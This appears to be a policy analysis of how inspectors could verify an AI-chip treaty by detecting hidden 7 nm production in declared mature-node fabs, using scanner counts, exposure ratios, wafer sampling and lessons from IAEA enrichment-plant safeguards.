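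Outside upgrades make a scanner's model name a less reliable guide to what it can do. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which follows a Financial Times report, describes independent engineers fitting better wafer stages, optics, sensors and control systems to installed scanners. An agency that ranked scanners by the overlay ASML specified at delivery could underestimate some upgraded ones. Software can also extend a scanner's capabilities. In December 2024, BIS restricted software that could unlock configurations useful for multi-patterning, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Inspectors could measure the overlay on a test wafer instead of relying on the original specification.

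Counting Nikon's scanners requires a separate set of records. A supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* said that most Chinese production lines used ASML or Nikon machines. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of immersion scanner shipments at 90%. If that share also applied in China, about 38 scanners would be missing from CTS's total. The true number could be quite different, but a complete count would require Japan's participation.

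Scanners made in China would be harder to cover. A 2015 Chinese industrial roadmap called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In July 2026, The Information reported that a Chinese company, which TechCentral.ie identifies as Aishengna, had started making them. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that the first machines should go to Chinese fabs for evaluation and production. Aishengna plans about 25 scanners in total by the end of 2027.

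Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has published their speed or overlay, and that the companies involved have not confirmed the report. It adds that SMIC has been running a domestic immersion scanner since September 2025. The Financial Times compared that scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, which is older than the 1980 series.

Even so, 25 Chinese scanners would be enough for about a dozen small hidden lines at two scanners each, if they worked as well as ASML's. A fab could also use a Chinese scanner openly for its 28 nm layers, which would free an ASML scanner for hidden 7 nm work without changing ASML's list. An agency would therefore have to compare the combined capacity of both makes with the declared output.

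Because the Chinese government owns Aishengna, an agency could not rely on Aishengna's records alone. HotHardware reports that the scanners depend on critical foreign parts, mostly from Japan, so the suppliers of those parts might provide a partial check. An agency could compare parts shipments with declared production to estimate how many scanners Aishengna had made, at least until Chinese-made parts replaced the foreign ones.

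### What a verifier would lose if ASML left

Supporters of ending service argue that China's scanners could otherwise keep running indefinitely, as the American Enterprise Institute puts it. The existing fleet matters even if China buys no more machines. Brown told ChinaTalk that if China used every scanner it already has for AI chips, its output could be about a tenth of US production through 2035. That would leave the US far ahead, but it could still be a huge violation of a treaty limiting AI chips.

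Gilli and colleagues argue that access to an EUV scanner can speed up work on individual parts but cannot transfer the experience needed to integrate and maintain the whole system. This is a reason to doubt @lithos_graphein's prediction that China would learn to build competitive scanners by taking over ASML's fleet. The argument is weaker for immersion scanners, because they are simpler and Chinese engineers already seem able to upgrade them.

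How much ending service would help a treaty depends on the size of the hidden line. Losing most of its scanners would badly damage China's large-scale production. But even if nine out of ten of the roughly 350 scanners failed, about 35 would remain. A small hidden line needs only a few, and its owner could keep them running with parts from the failed ones. Ending service would therefore do least to stop the lines that are hardest to find, and it would also leave ASML's information about the whole fleet out of date.

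Governments could instead allow servicing on condition that the fab lets ASML report each scanner's location and use. US officials could impose this condition under the late version of the MATCH Act that requires permission for servicing, if they were willing to grant permission. The Netherlands could add a similar condition to its export licences. China would have to accept the reporting, and ASML would need legal protection for disclosing customers' data.

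ASML could settle much of the argument by disclosing three things, in confidence if necessary:

- the serial number, model and last known location of every immersion scanner it has sold to China, with the date of its engineers' last visit
- the data that reaches ASML from each scanner, including whether it counts exposures
- whether ASML can detect outside upgrades or limit a scanner's performance remotely

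Some of this information can clearly be collected. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, breaks down toolmakers' sales in China by type of customer, including figures for the first months of 2025. That breakdown requires records of who bought what, but not of where the machines are now.

The Dutch government has required licences for the 1980 series since September 2024, so it should also have records covering the 89 scanners that CTS counts for 2025, about a quarter of the total. Ball (2025) told a House hearing that the Netherlands lets certain Chinese firms buy these scanners for older chips. But the government has not published its criteria for choosing which fabs may receive them, according to Lianhe Zaobao. It could disclose the buyers, the nodes they declared and whether anyone checked the fabs afterwards.

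If ASML receives exposure counts and alignment settings, a verifier would lose the best outside evidence of how fabs use their scanners in a cut-off. The loss would be smaller if ASML has only delivery addresses and visit dates, because inspectors with a right to enter could read the serial numbers off the machines.

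## What inspectors inside the fab could check

Inspectors with a right to enter a fab could read the serial numbers off its scanners themselves. With more access, they could learn more about what the scanners print, but they would also see more of what the owner wants to keep private. The table ranks six checks from least to most intrusive.

| Check | What inspectors need | How an owner could defeat it | What covers the gap |
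| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk-through | Entry to every room | Run hidden wafers on declared tools | Exposure counts, wafer measurement |
| Tool inventory | Serial numbers and chamber types | Use spare capacity, or remove chambers before a visit | Toolmakers' records, short notice |
| Mask records | A list of masks for each product | Carry the hidden masks out | Scanner logs, mask-makers' orders |
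| Exposure counts | Several months of scanner logs | Edit the logs or overstate the declared layers | Mask records, wafer balance |
| Wafer balance | Deliveries, shipments and scrap | Leave hidden wafers out at both ends | Monitored exits, a count of wafers inside |
| Measuring part-made wafers | Any pod in the building and a microscope | Keep hidden pods out of reach | Walk-through, transport logs, interviews |

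The examples below again use the fab that declares 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and secretly starts 3,000 at 7 nm.

### Rooms and tools

On a walk-through, inspectors could find an EUV scanner, a room that isn't on the floor plan or a track carrying wafers into another building. If the hidden line shared the declared tools, inspectors might see only one or two more scanners than they expected.

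Inspectors would learn more from repeated visits if they kept a record of the fab's layout. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors compare what they see in uranium enrichment plants with reference photographs. At newer plants they also survey rooms with a laser range finder, as Durst, McGinnis and colleagues explain in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (2009). Repeating a similar survey in a fab could reveal a new wall or machine, although fabs often replace equipment for ordinary reasons.

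Inspectors who inventory the equipment down to chamber type might find extra chambers for atomic layer deposition or epitaxy, but a small hidden line might not need extra ones. The owner could also remove a suspicious chamber before a visit, though that is harder with only a few hours' notice.

Inspectors counting exposures would still need the inventory, because a scanner missing from it would also be missing from the counts. They could check the inventory against the toolmakers' delivery records.

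### Masks

A fab needs a set of masks to print each product. A 7 nm chip needs about 83 masks and a 28 nm chip needs 40 to 50, so if the fab were secretly making a 7 nm chip, a list of masks by product would show one unusually large set. The total number of masks would reveal much less. In a fab with 100 products and 45 masks for each, the hidden product would add less than 2% to the total of 4,500.

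Examining the mask patterns might not help either. With quadruple patterning, the mask for the fins in SMIC's N+3 process probably prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm. That is coarser than the pitch of the finest wires on a typical 28 nm chip, so an inspector could mistake it for an ordinary mask.

The owner could also remove the masks before a visit. If the scanners log which mask they load for each exposure, inspectors could ask to see any mask that is in the log but missing from the store. They could also check orders placed with mask-makers, unless the owner makes its own masks.

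### Exposures per finished wafer

Inspectors could divide the number of immersion exposures in a month by the number of finished wafers. If the declared process uses 10 immersion exposures per wafer, the result should be close to 10. Exposures on hidden wafers would raise the result, because the count of finished wafers would not include those wafers.

The table assumes 35 immersion exposures per 7 nm wafer, as in the earlier examples. In the fourth row, the owner has only three scanners and makes fewer declared wafers to free up time on them.

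| Monthly production | Immersion exposures | Declared wafers finished | Exposures per finished wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared wafers only | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10.0 |
| 3,000 hidden wafers added | 505,000 | 40,000 | 12.6 |
| 3,000 added, with 30% of their exposures reprinted | 536,500 | 40,000 | 13.4 |
| 3,000 hidden wafers displacing declared ones | 421,500 | 31,650 | 13.3 |
| 30,000 hidden wafers added | 1,450,000 | 40,000 | 36.3 |

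This test has an advantage over counting scanners, because spare capacity does not affect it. A fourth scanner that stands idle adds no exposures.

An honest fab's ratio would be above 10 because it has to reprint some layers. Reprinting 5% of them would raise the ratio to 10.5, and reaching 12.6 would require reprinting 26%. Growth also raises the ratio, since the fab exposes wafers weeks before it finishes them. If wafer starts grew by 5% a month, the ratio would be about 3% too high. Inspectors could correct for both effects with rework records and several months of data.

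Even so, an uncertainty of 5% could hide about 570 advanced wafers a month. At a 20% yield, that would be enough for about 80,000 working dies of the largest possible size a year. A hidden process would also be harder to detect if it used spacers to reduce the number of exposures. With 25 immersion exposures per wafer instead of 35, the 3,000 hidden wafers would raise the ratio only to 11.9.

To lower the ratio of exposures to finished wafers from 12.6 to 10, the owner would have to delete 105,000 exposures from the logs or report 10,500 nonexistent finished wafers each month. Declaring the 3,000 hidden wafers as 28 nm output would lower the ratio only to 11.7. Inspectors might detect the deletions from toolmakers' data, if the scanners report their exposures, and would detect the nonexistent wafers through a wafer balance.

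The owner could more easily claim that the declared process uses 13 immersion exposures. Inspectors could then ask to see the masks for the three extra layers and check in the logs whether the scanners had ever used them on declared wafers.

### Wafers in and out

Every wafer that enters a fab must leave as a finished wafer or scrap, or still be inside. The hidden line needs 3,000 more blank wafers a month, an increase of 7.5%. If the owner reported every delivery, inspectors would notice that the declared output and scrap did not account for all the wafers delivered.

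But if the owner left the hidden wafers out of both the deliveries and the shipments, the records would still match. The wafers would also be easy to carry, since a standard pod holds 25 and 3,000 a month would fill only four pods a day. Inspectors would need cameras or guards at the exits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists continuous monitoring of a site's perimeter and gates among the methods for declared nuclear facilities.

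Inspectors who counted the wafers inside the fab would still find an excess of about 15%, but they would have to allow for the test wafers that fabs use to check their tools.

A daily declaration that the owner couldn't change later would make it riskier to falsify records. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, describe such a "mailbox" for enrichment plants. The operator enters data about each uranium container into a tamper-resistant computer and keeps the container on site for an agreed time. Inspectors who arrive at random times can then compare the containers with the entries. The operator has to hold containers longer if inspectors visit less often, and Boyer and colleagues calculated holding times of 32 days for 6 visits a year and 11 days for 18.

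A fab might not need a holding period, because even a 28 nm wafer spends about 40 days in production. The owner could record each group of wafers and its product when production begins. Any pod without a record would then be a violation, whatever was on its wafers.

### Measuring part-made wafers

Fins on a logic wafer would directly contradict a declaration that the fab makes only planar chips, whereas an honest fab might have an innocent explanation for unusual totals. In N+3, the fin pitch (about 32 nm) and gate pitch (57 nm) are both well below the 76 nm limit for a single immersion exposure, so inspectors who measured either would know that the fab had used multi-patterning or EUV. They would not need to know the fab's capacity or the number of layers in its declared process.

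Inspectors could make many of these measurements with the fab's own electron microscopes. To guard against a rigged microscope, they could first use it to measure a wafer of their own with lines of known spacing. Inspectors at enrichment plants weigh uranium under a similar arrangement. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, they get the most accurate weights from the operator's scales, and the operator has to let them check the calibration, for example with sealed weights.

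Inspectors can't see the fins with a top-down microscope once later layers cover them. A laboratory would then have to cut a thin slice from one of the chips, which would make the wafer unsaleable. A wafer in its first days of production has no fins yet, so inspectors could record its number and measure it on their next visit.

Each hidden wafer takes 80 to 85 days to process, so if the owner learned of a visit a week in advance and stopped starting new ones, more than ten weeks' worth would still be in the fab. The owner would have to remove about 8,000 wafers, or 320 full pods. With two hours' notice, that would mean moving a pod every 22 seconds. An automated track might be fast enough, but some of the wafers would be inside machines, and the transport log would include the unusual traffic unless someone altered it.

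The owner could also say the wafers were for development, unless the agreement limited how many development wafers a fab could make and required the fab to declare them in advance.

### How many wafers to draw

Inspectors wouldn't have to measure every wafer. If a fraction *f* of the wafers is advanced and inspectors draw *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The hidden line starts 3,000 of the fab's 43,000 wafers each month, or about 7%. If inspectors drew 42 of the fab's wafers at random, their chance of catching at least one from the hidden line would be 1 − 0.93⁴², or about 95%.

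Inspectors could do even better by sampling the wafers in the fab on the day of a visit. Advanced wafers stay about twice as long as declared ones, so they make up about 13% of those present. The table gives the number of wafers needed for a 95% chance with each method.

| Hidden wafers a month | Share of starts | Wafers to draw | Share of wafers in the fab | Wafers to draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
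| 30,000 | 43% | 6 | 60% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 7% | 42 | 13% | 22 |
| 300 | 0.7% | about 400 | 1.5% | about 200 |

Even the line of 300 wafers a month could make about 43,000 large dies a year at a 20% yield. Inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding it if they measured 200 wafers in one visit or 42 wafers in each of five visits.

These figures hold only if inspectors can draw wafers from every lot in the fab. A lot is a group of wafers that share a pod and follow the same route. Some lots will be inside machines, in storage or on hold for engineering tests, and the owner might have moved others to a linked building. If the owner kept four out of five lots of advanced wafers out of the draw, only about 1.5% of the monthly wafer starts available to inspectors would be advanced. Drawing 42 wafers would then give inspectors less than an even chance of finding an advanced one. If the owner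 kept all the advanced lots out, inspectors would find no advanced wafers however many they measured.

Inspectors should make their own list of the pods on the tracks, in storage and at the machines, and compare it with the fab owner's list. Staff might know about lots missing from both lists. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews.

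The formula also assumes independent draws, so each wafer should come from a different pod. The wafers in a pod are probably all of the same kind, so drawing 42 wafers from only two pods would give a chance of about 14%.

Boyer and colleagues use the same formula to decide how often to visit an enrichment plant. In their example, the operator needs 19 days to make a significant amount of undeclared uranium, and inspectors need 13 random visits a year for an even chance of arriving during that time. If a fab made a single batch of advanced wafers over 80 days, 13 visits a year would give inspectors about a 96% chance of arriving while the batch was there, but they would still have to pick one of its wafers to check. A line that made advanced wafers all year would have some in the fab at every visit.

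### Trade secrets and managed access

Chipmakers have good reasons not to want inspectors in their fabs. Competitors would value their recipes and yield data, and a contract manufacturer also has to protect its customers' designs. Under an agreement between the United States and China, some inspectors might come from a country whose companies compete with the fab. An owner could therefore refuse to open wafer pods or hand over logs even if the fab made only the mature-node chips it had declared.

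Managed access is the usual way to protect trade or security secrets during inspections, through rules that still let inspectors verify a claim. The IAEA's enrichment guide gives examples such as fixed inspection routes that keep proprietary technology out of view. Plants may cover sensitive equipment only if they cannot protect it by restricting access to the area. Sensitive documents can stay on site under both IAEA and state seals.

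Inspectors can also have a legal duty to keep secrets. A protocol between the IAEA and the UK government (2018) restates the agency's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets".

Managed access to a fab could work like this:

| Check | What inspectors would see | What could stay covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk-through | Rooms, machines and tracks | Control screens and documents |
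| Tool inventory | Serial numbers and chamber types | Recipes |
| Mask records | Number and type of masks for each product | Patterns and customers' names |
| Exposure counts | Monthly totals for each mask | Scanner settings |
| Wafer balance | Number of wafers and their lot numbers | Prices and yields |
| Wafer measurement | Whether the finest pitch is below 76 nm | Circuit layout |

If the recipes were covered, inspectors could not see whether any were for etching fins. They could largely make up for this by measuring wafers, because a fin-etching recipe would be useful to a hidden line only if it left fins on the wafers.

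A competitor would learn little from pitch measurements of an honest owner's part-made wafers, unless the product was not yet on sale. Anyone can buy a 28 nm chip, cut it open and measure the same pitches, as TechInsights did with SMIC's 7 nm chip.

An information barrier, a device that processes an instrument's data and shows inspectors only the conclusion, could keep even that measurement private. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, describes how British and Norwegian organisations studied information barriers and managed access for nuclear arms control. In a fab, a sealed computer attached to the microscope could show a red light if the pitch was below 76 nm and a green one otherwise. The owner would need to be sure that the computer stored no images, and the inspectors would need to be sure that it didn't always show green. Testing it with wafers of known pitch would not address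 the owner's concern, and would address the inspectors' only in part, since a rigged device might detect the test.

### How inspectors got into centrifuge halls

International inspectors have faced a similar problem in uranium enrichment plants. Gas centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched and potentially usable in weapons. An operator could secretly make highly enriched uranium in a plant declared for low enrichment by connecting the centrifuges differently. Inspectors would have to check for this inside the centrifuge halls, but the centrifuges' design is secret.

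The dispute began when IAEA inspectors asked to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and the operator refused. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the US national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors could give no assurance about enrichment from outside the halls. Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, particularly about access, had delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

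From November 1980 to March 1983, the six countries with centrifuge technology worked on a solution with two inspection agencies, the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The countries were the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The last three jointly owned an enrichment business but struggled to agree on a common position. According to Walker, Britain and West Germany feared by late 1981 that the Dutch would settle the terms for Almelo without them.

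*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), a US contribution to the project, examined 290 combinations of instruments, locations and rules and reduced them to ten candidates. In one arrangement, the plant's own staff would carry a sealed instrument through the hall while the inspector waited outside. Gordon and colleagues considered this the most technically difficult option, because the inspector would need proof of where the instrument was and that the staff were using it correctly.

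The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, which let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking, without announcing the visit. For plants up to a certain size, the project expected 4 to 12 such visits a year, plus 12 to 15 visits to check the uranium outside the halls. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that the project judged the approach effective, thought it minimised the risk of revealing secrets, and wanted it to apply equally to every country with the technology.

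Inside a centrifuge hall, inspectors look for changes in the pipework and undeclared equipment for adding or removing uranium. They can also measure the gamma rays coming from a pipe. *Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology* (Swindle, 1985) describes a method for determining whether the gas inside exceeds 20% enrichment. According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors do not need to examine the centrifuges' rotors or bearings. The plant keeps the inspectors' reference photographs in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities.

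The compromise still limits what inspectors can do. Durst and colleagues report that plants seldom let them take gas samples from the halls, so inspectors rely on other methods, such as wiping surfaces for traces of uranium. Some countries do not allow unannounced visits at night, at weekends or on holidays. An operator might exploit those gaps, but they would matter less in a fab, because an advanced wafer stays there through several weekends.

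The project also did not consider that an operator might bring in undeclared uranium to make extra low-enriched uranium, so inspectors did not look for this. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that inspectors could not detect it, even though they were visiting enrichment plants up to 17 to 21 times a year. The IAEA had begun to address the problem seriously only the year before. Fab inspectors could make the same mistake if they accounted only for the wafers that the owner had declared.

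### Where fabs differ from enrichment plants

A fab owner can switch to an advanced product by loading different masks and recipes into the same machines, so photographs of the cleanroom might look the same before and after. By contrast, an operator who wants to make highly enriched uranium in a low-enrichment plant may have to rearrange pipes, and inspectors can check for this by comparing the pipes with their photographs.

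Uranium is also easier to detect than advanced chips. Inspectors can measure it through a pipe wall and find traces of it on nearby surfaces. Swabbing a machine can't reveal the fin pitch of a wafer, so fab inspectors would have to open the wafer pods, which requires much closer access to the product.

Inspectors at a centrifuge plant can measure enrichment without learning the most sensitive secrets, which are in the rotors. At a fab, they would need to measure the chips' dimensions, which the owner may consider confidential for a new product. The closest equivalent to the 20% enrichment test would be a device that reported only whether the pitch was above or below 76 nm, but someone would have to build one that both sides trusted.

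The politics would probably be harder too. Most of the countries in the Hexapartite project were allies, and they still needed more than two years of talks after a decade of delay. The United States and China would have to agree on inspections of an industry in which they compete. But many fabs around the world run 28 nm processes, so the process is less secret than a centrifuge.

Strict inspections of declared fabs could also encourage a government to build an undeclared one. Baker found that the strongest inspection system for nuclear non-proliferation had no known major failures, but an earlier system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

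### What AI proposals specify for fabs

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements include some of these checks, but mostly to count or trace AI chips at fabs known to make them. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors measure chip production and confirm that the chips follow any agreed hardware rules. They also suggest sampling chips midway through production, which could help identify the node. Baker proposes keeping accounts of chips and tools, checking the fab's design, monitoring exits and placing instruments on the production line.

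*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes a registry of important production facilities and notes that fewer than 20 make the most advanced AI chips. Checking which nodes declared mature fabs are running would involve many more sites. The paper also sets a demanding standard for verification, which should make cheating many times more expensive, perhaps more than 100 times. Counting scanners probably couldn't meet that standard for a small hidden line.

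Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections among the ways to find existing AI chips. A party can demand one when it suspects a violation. These inspections could also be useful in fabs. If an agency's exposure counts looked wrong, the agency could demand to open pods the same day instead of waiting for the next random visit.

An agreement would also need to specify the notice period, how many wafers to sample, what pitch counts as a violation, and which areas an owner may keep off limits to inspectors. The Hexapartite project set the notice period and expected number of visits for centrifuge plants, but fabs would need their own figures.

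It is unclear whether anyone has tried these checks in a working fab. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade an inspection system. A company that openly makes both planar and FinFET chips in one building could host such an exercise by giving inspectors a declaration that left out the FinFET wafers and letting them visit at random. Because the company would know how many wafers were hidden, the trial could measure how many lots the inspectors missed, how often they suspected a correctly declared product, and how much production time the fab lost to each visit.
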